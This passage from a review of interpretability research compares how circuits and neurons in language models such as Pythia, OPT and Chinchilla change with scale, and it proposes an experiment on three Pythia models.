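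Shuffling the small model's scores made predictions for the Llama 3B model worse on every task, so the scores do contribute some information. For subtraction, faithfulness fell from 0.49 to 0.25, even though the conversion had not been trained on subtraction. But training the conversion requires many runs of the large model, so the predictions depend on both models. When transfer is poor, the large model may work differently, or the conversion may simply fail to match the right components.

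### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

Most circuit studies use small models, but Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, examined Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it gives the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Of its 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. Copying the activations of these 45 components from one question into the model's run on another recovered most of its performance on the first question.

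Some of the heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. The researchers compressed the information these heads use to find the letter into three dimensions without harming performance. They suspected this information represented an item's place in a list. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance, so the explanation is incomplete.

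This shows that patching works in a very large model, but not how the circuit changes with size, because the smaller models could not do the task. The 7-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 26% of the time, where chance is 25%, compared with 68% for the largest model. The smaller model's accuracy rose to 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it contained some of the knowledge but could not connect it to a letter. The 45 components are also only the end of the circuit, so their number isn't comparable with the circuit sizes in Pythia. Lieberum and colleagues left the neurons inside the 13 MLP layers to future work.

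### The findings side by side

| Study | What it measures | Largest model | Text or task | Result with size | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | Dead neurons and token detectors | 66B | 5 to 20 million tokens of mixed text | More of both | None |
| Dravid and colleagues | Neurons that match across models | About 30B | About 10 million tokens | Number rises, share falls | None in the matching |
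| *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* | Share of activations a model can lose | 32B | Nine tests | Usually rises | Setting activations to zero |
| Tigges and colleagues | Heads and MLP layers in circuits | 2.8B | Four tasks | Number tends to rise, known steps persist | Patching |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Connections in circuits | 1.4B | Copying and verb agreement | Number tends to rise, share falls for copying | Patching and transfer between conditions |
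| Shao and colleagues | How well a small model's circuit predicts a larger one's | 8B | Six tasks | Works best from 1B to 3B | Partial patching |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Components that act directly on the answer | 70B | Multiple-choice questions | Smaller models can't do the task | Patching |

The approaches broadly agree that larger models tend to use more parts, but a smaller share of the parts they have. This holds for Rosetta neurons, the neurons that Gemma 3 models need, and heads in the copying task. The agreement is loose because the parts differ, and so do the reasons for counting them.

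Other findings are compatible but don't support each other. Larger OPT models have more token detectors, and the steps for the John and Mary task persist in larger Pythia models. The detectors are in MLP layers, while attention heads carry out the steps, so one could change without the other.

The studies come closest to conflicting in their interpretations. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models reason in more distinct stages, while Tigges and colleagues found the same steps at every size they tested. But Voita and colleagues based their suggestion on a pattern that appeared only in OPT models with at least 13 billion parameters, and Tigges and colleagues studied circuits in Pythia models only up to 2.8 billion. The OPT models in which oscillating neurons disappear are also larger than that. Nobody has shown a direct conflict, but the studies hardly overlap enough to reveal one.

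### Should more dedicated neurons make circuits simpler?

If a large model can give a feature its own neuron instead of storing it in superposition, a circuit that uses the feature might need fewer neurons. Larger circuits in larger models might therefore seem to be evidence against the idea that neurons become more dedicated as models grow.

Neuron statistics and circuit studies don't agree, because the circuit studies count a whole MLP layer as one component. Suppose a small model does a task with 40 shared neurons in four MLP layers, and a larger one does it with 12 dedicated neurons in six layers. The number of neurons falls by 70%, but the number of MLP layers in the circuit rises by half. A study that counts neurons would correctly report that the larger model has a simpler circuit, while a study that counts layers would correctly report a more complicated one.

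There are also reasons to doubt that dedicated neurons simplify circuits much. Token detectors are rare even in the largest OPT model, and a neuron that detects "keys" does not by itself make a later verb plural. Larger models may also have several near duplicates of a useful neuron, as GPT-2 does, and a faithful circuit may need to include all of them. No study described here has traced neuron circuits for the same task across several model sizes, so the question remains open.

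### Other things that change with size

Pythia is better suited to comparisons of size than most families, because all its models were trained on the same data with the same batch size. Its architecture still varies unevenly with size. For example, the 1b model has few attention heads for its size. In OPT, batch size and learning rate change with model size, and normalisation is also placed differently in the 350m model. Comparing models from different families adds differences in training data.

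Training data can also determine the size at which an ability appears. Lieberum and colleagues think Chinchilla's smaller versions fail at multiple-choice questions probably because such questions are rare in the training text, not because the task is inherently hard. A small model trained on more of them might develop a similar circuit.

Analysis settings can also vary between models, as the ACDC thresholds did. For copying, the number of examples used in the search also fell from 256 in the smallest model to 64 in the largest.

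### Running both approaches on the same neurons

Three Pythia models would make a good start. The 410m and 1.4b models both have 24 layers with 16 heads each, but the 1.4b model has twice as many neurons per layer (8,192 instead of 4,096), so comparing them would show the effect of width. The 1b model is as wide as the 1.4b model but has only 16 layers with 8 heads each, so comparing those two would show the combined effect of depth and the number of heads.

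Researchers could run the same 20 million tokens through each model and record how often each neuron activates, whether it is a token detector, and which neuron in another model matches it most closely. Pythia uses GELU, so they would need to repeat the counts with several definitions of "active". They could then trace neuron circuits for verb agreement and for completing years, using the same prompts in every model. They should compare circuits at equal faithfulness rather than at a common threshold, which may be stricter for one model than for another. Repeating the search on new sentences would show which neurons recur in the circuits.

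The tracing would take little compute. Arora and colleagues needed 9 GPU-seconds per prompt to trace addition in an 8-billion-parameter model, and at that rate 1,000 prompts would take 2.5 GPU-hours. The 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, including the search for thresholds.

If dedicated neurons simplify circuits, the 1.4b model should have more detectors than the 410m model, need fewer neurons for the same task, and have more detectors among the neurons it needs. Ablating those detectors should also do more harm than equally large changes to random neurons. If the 1.4b model has more detectors but its circuits are no smaller, researchers could ablate likely duplicates together to see whether the extra neurons are backups. If the detectors hardly appear in the circuits, researchers would learn little about how the model does these tasks by counting them.
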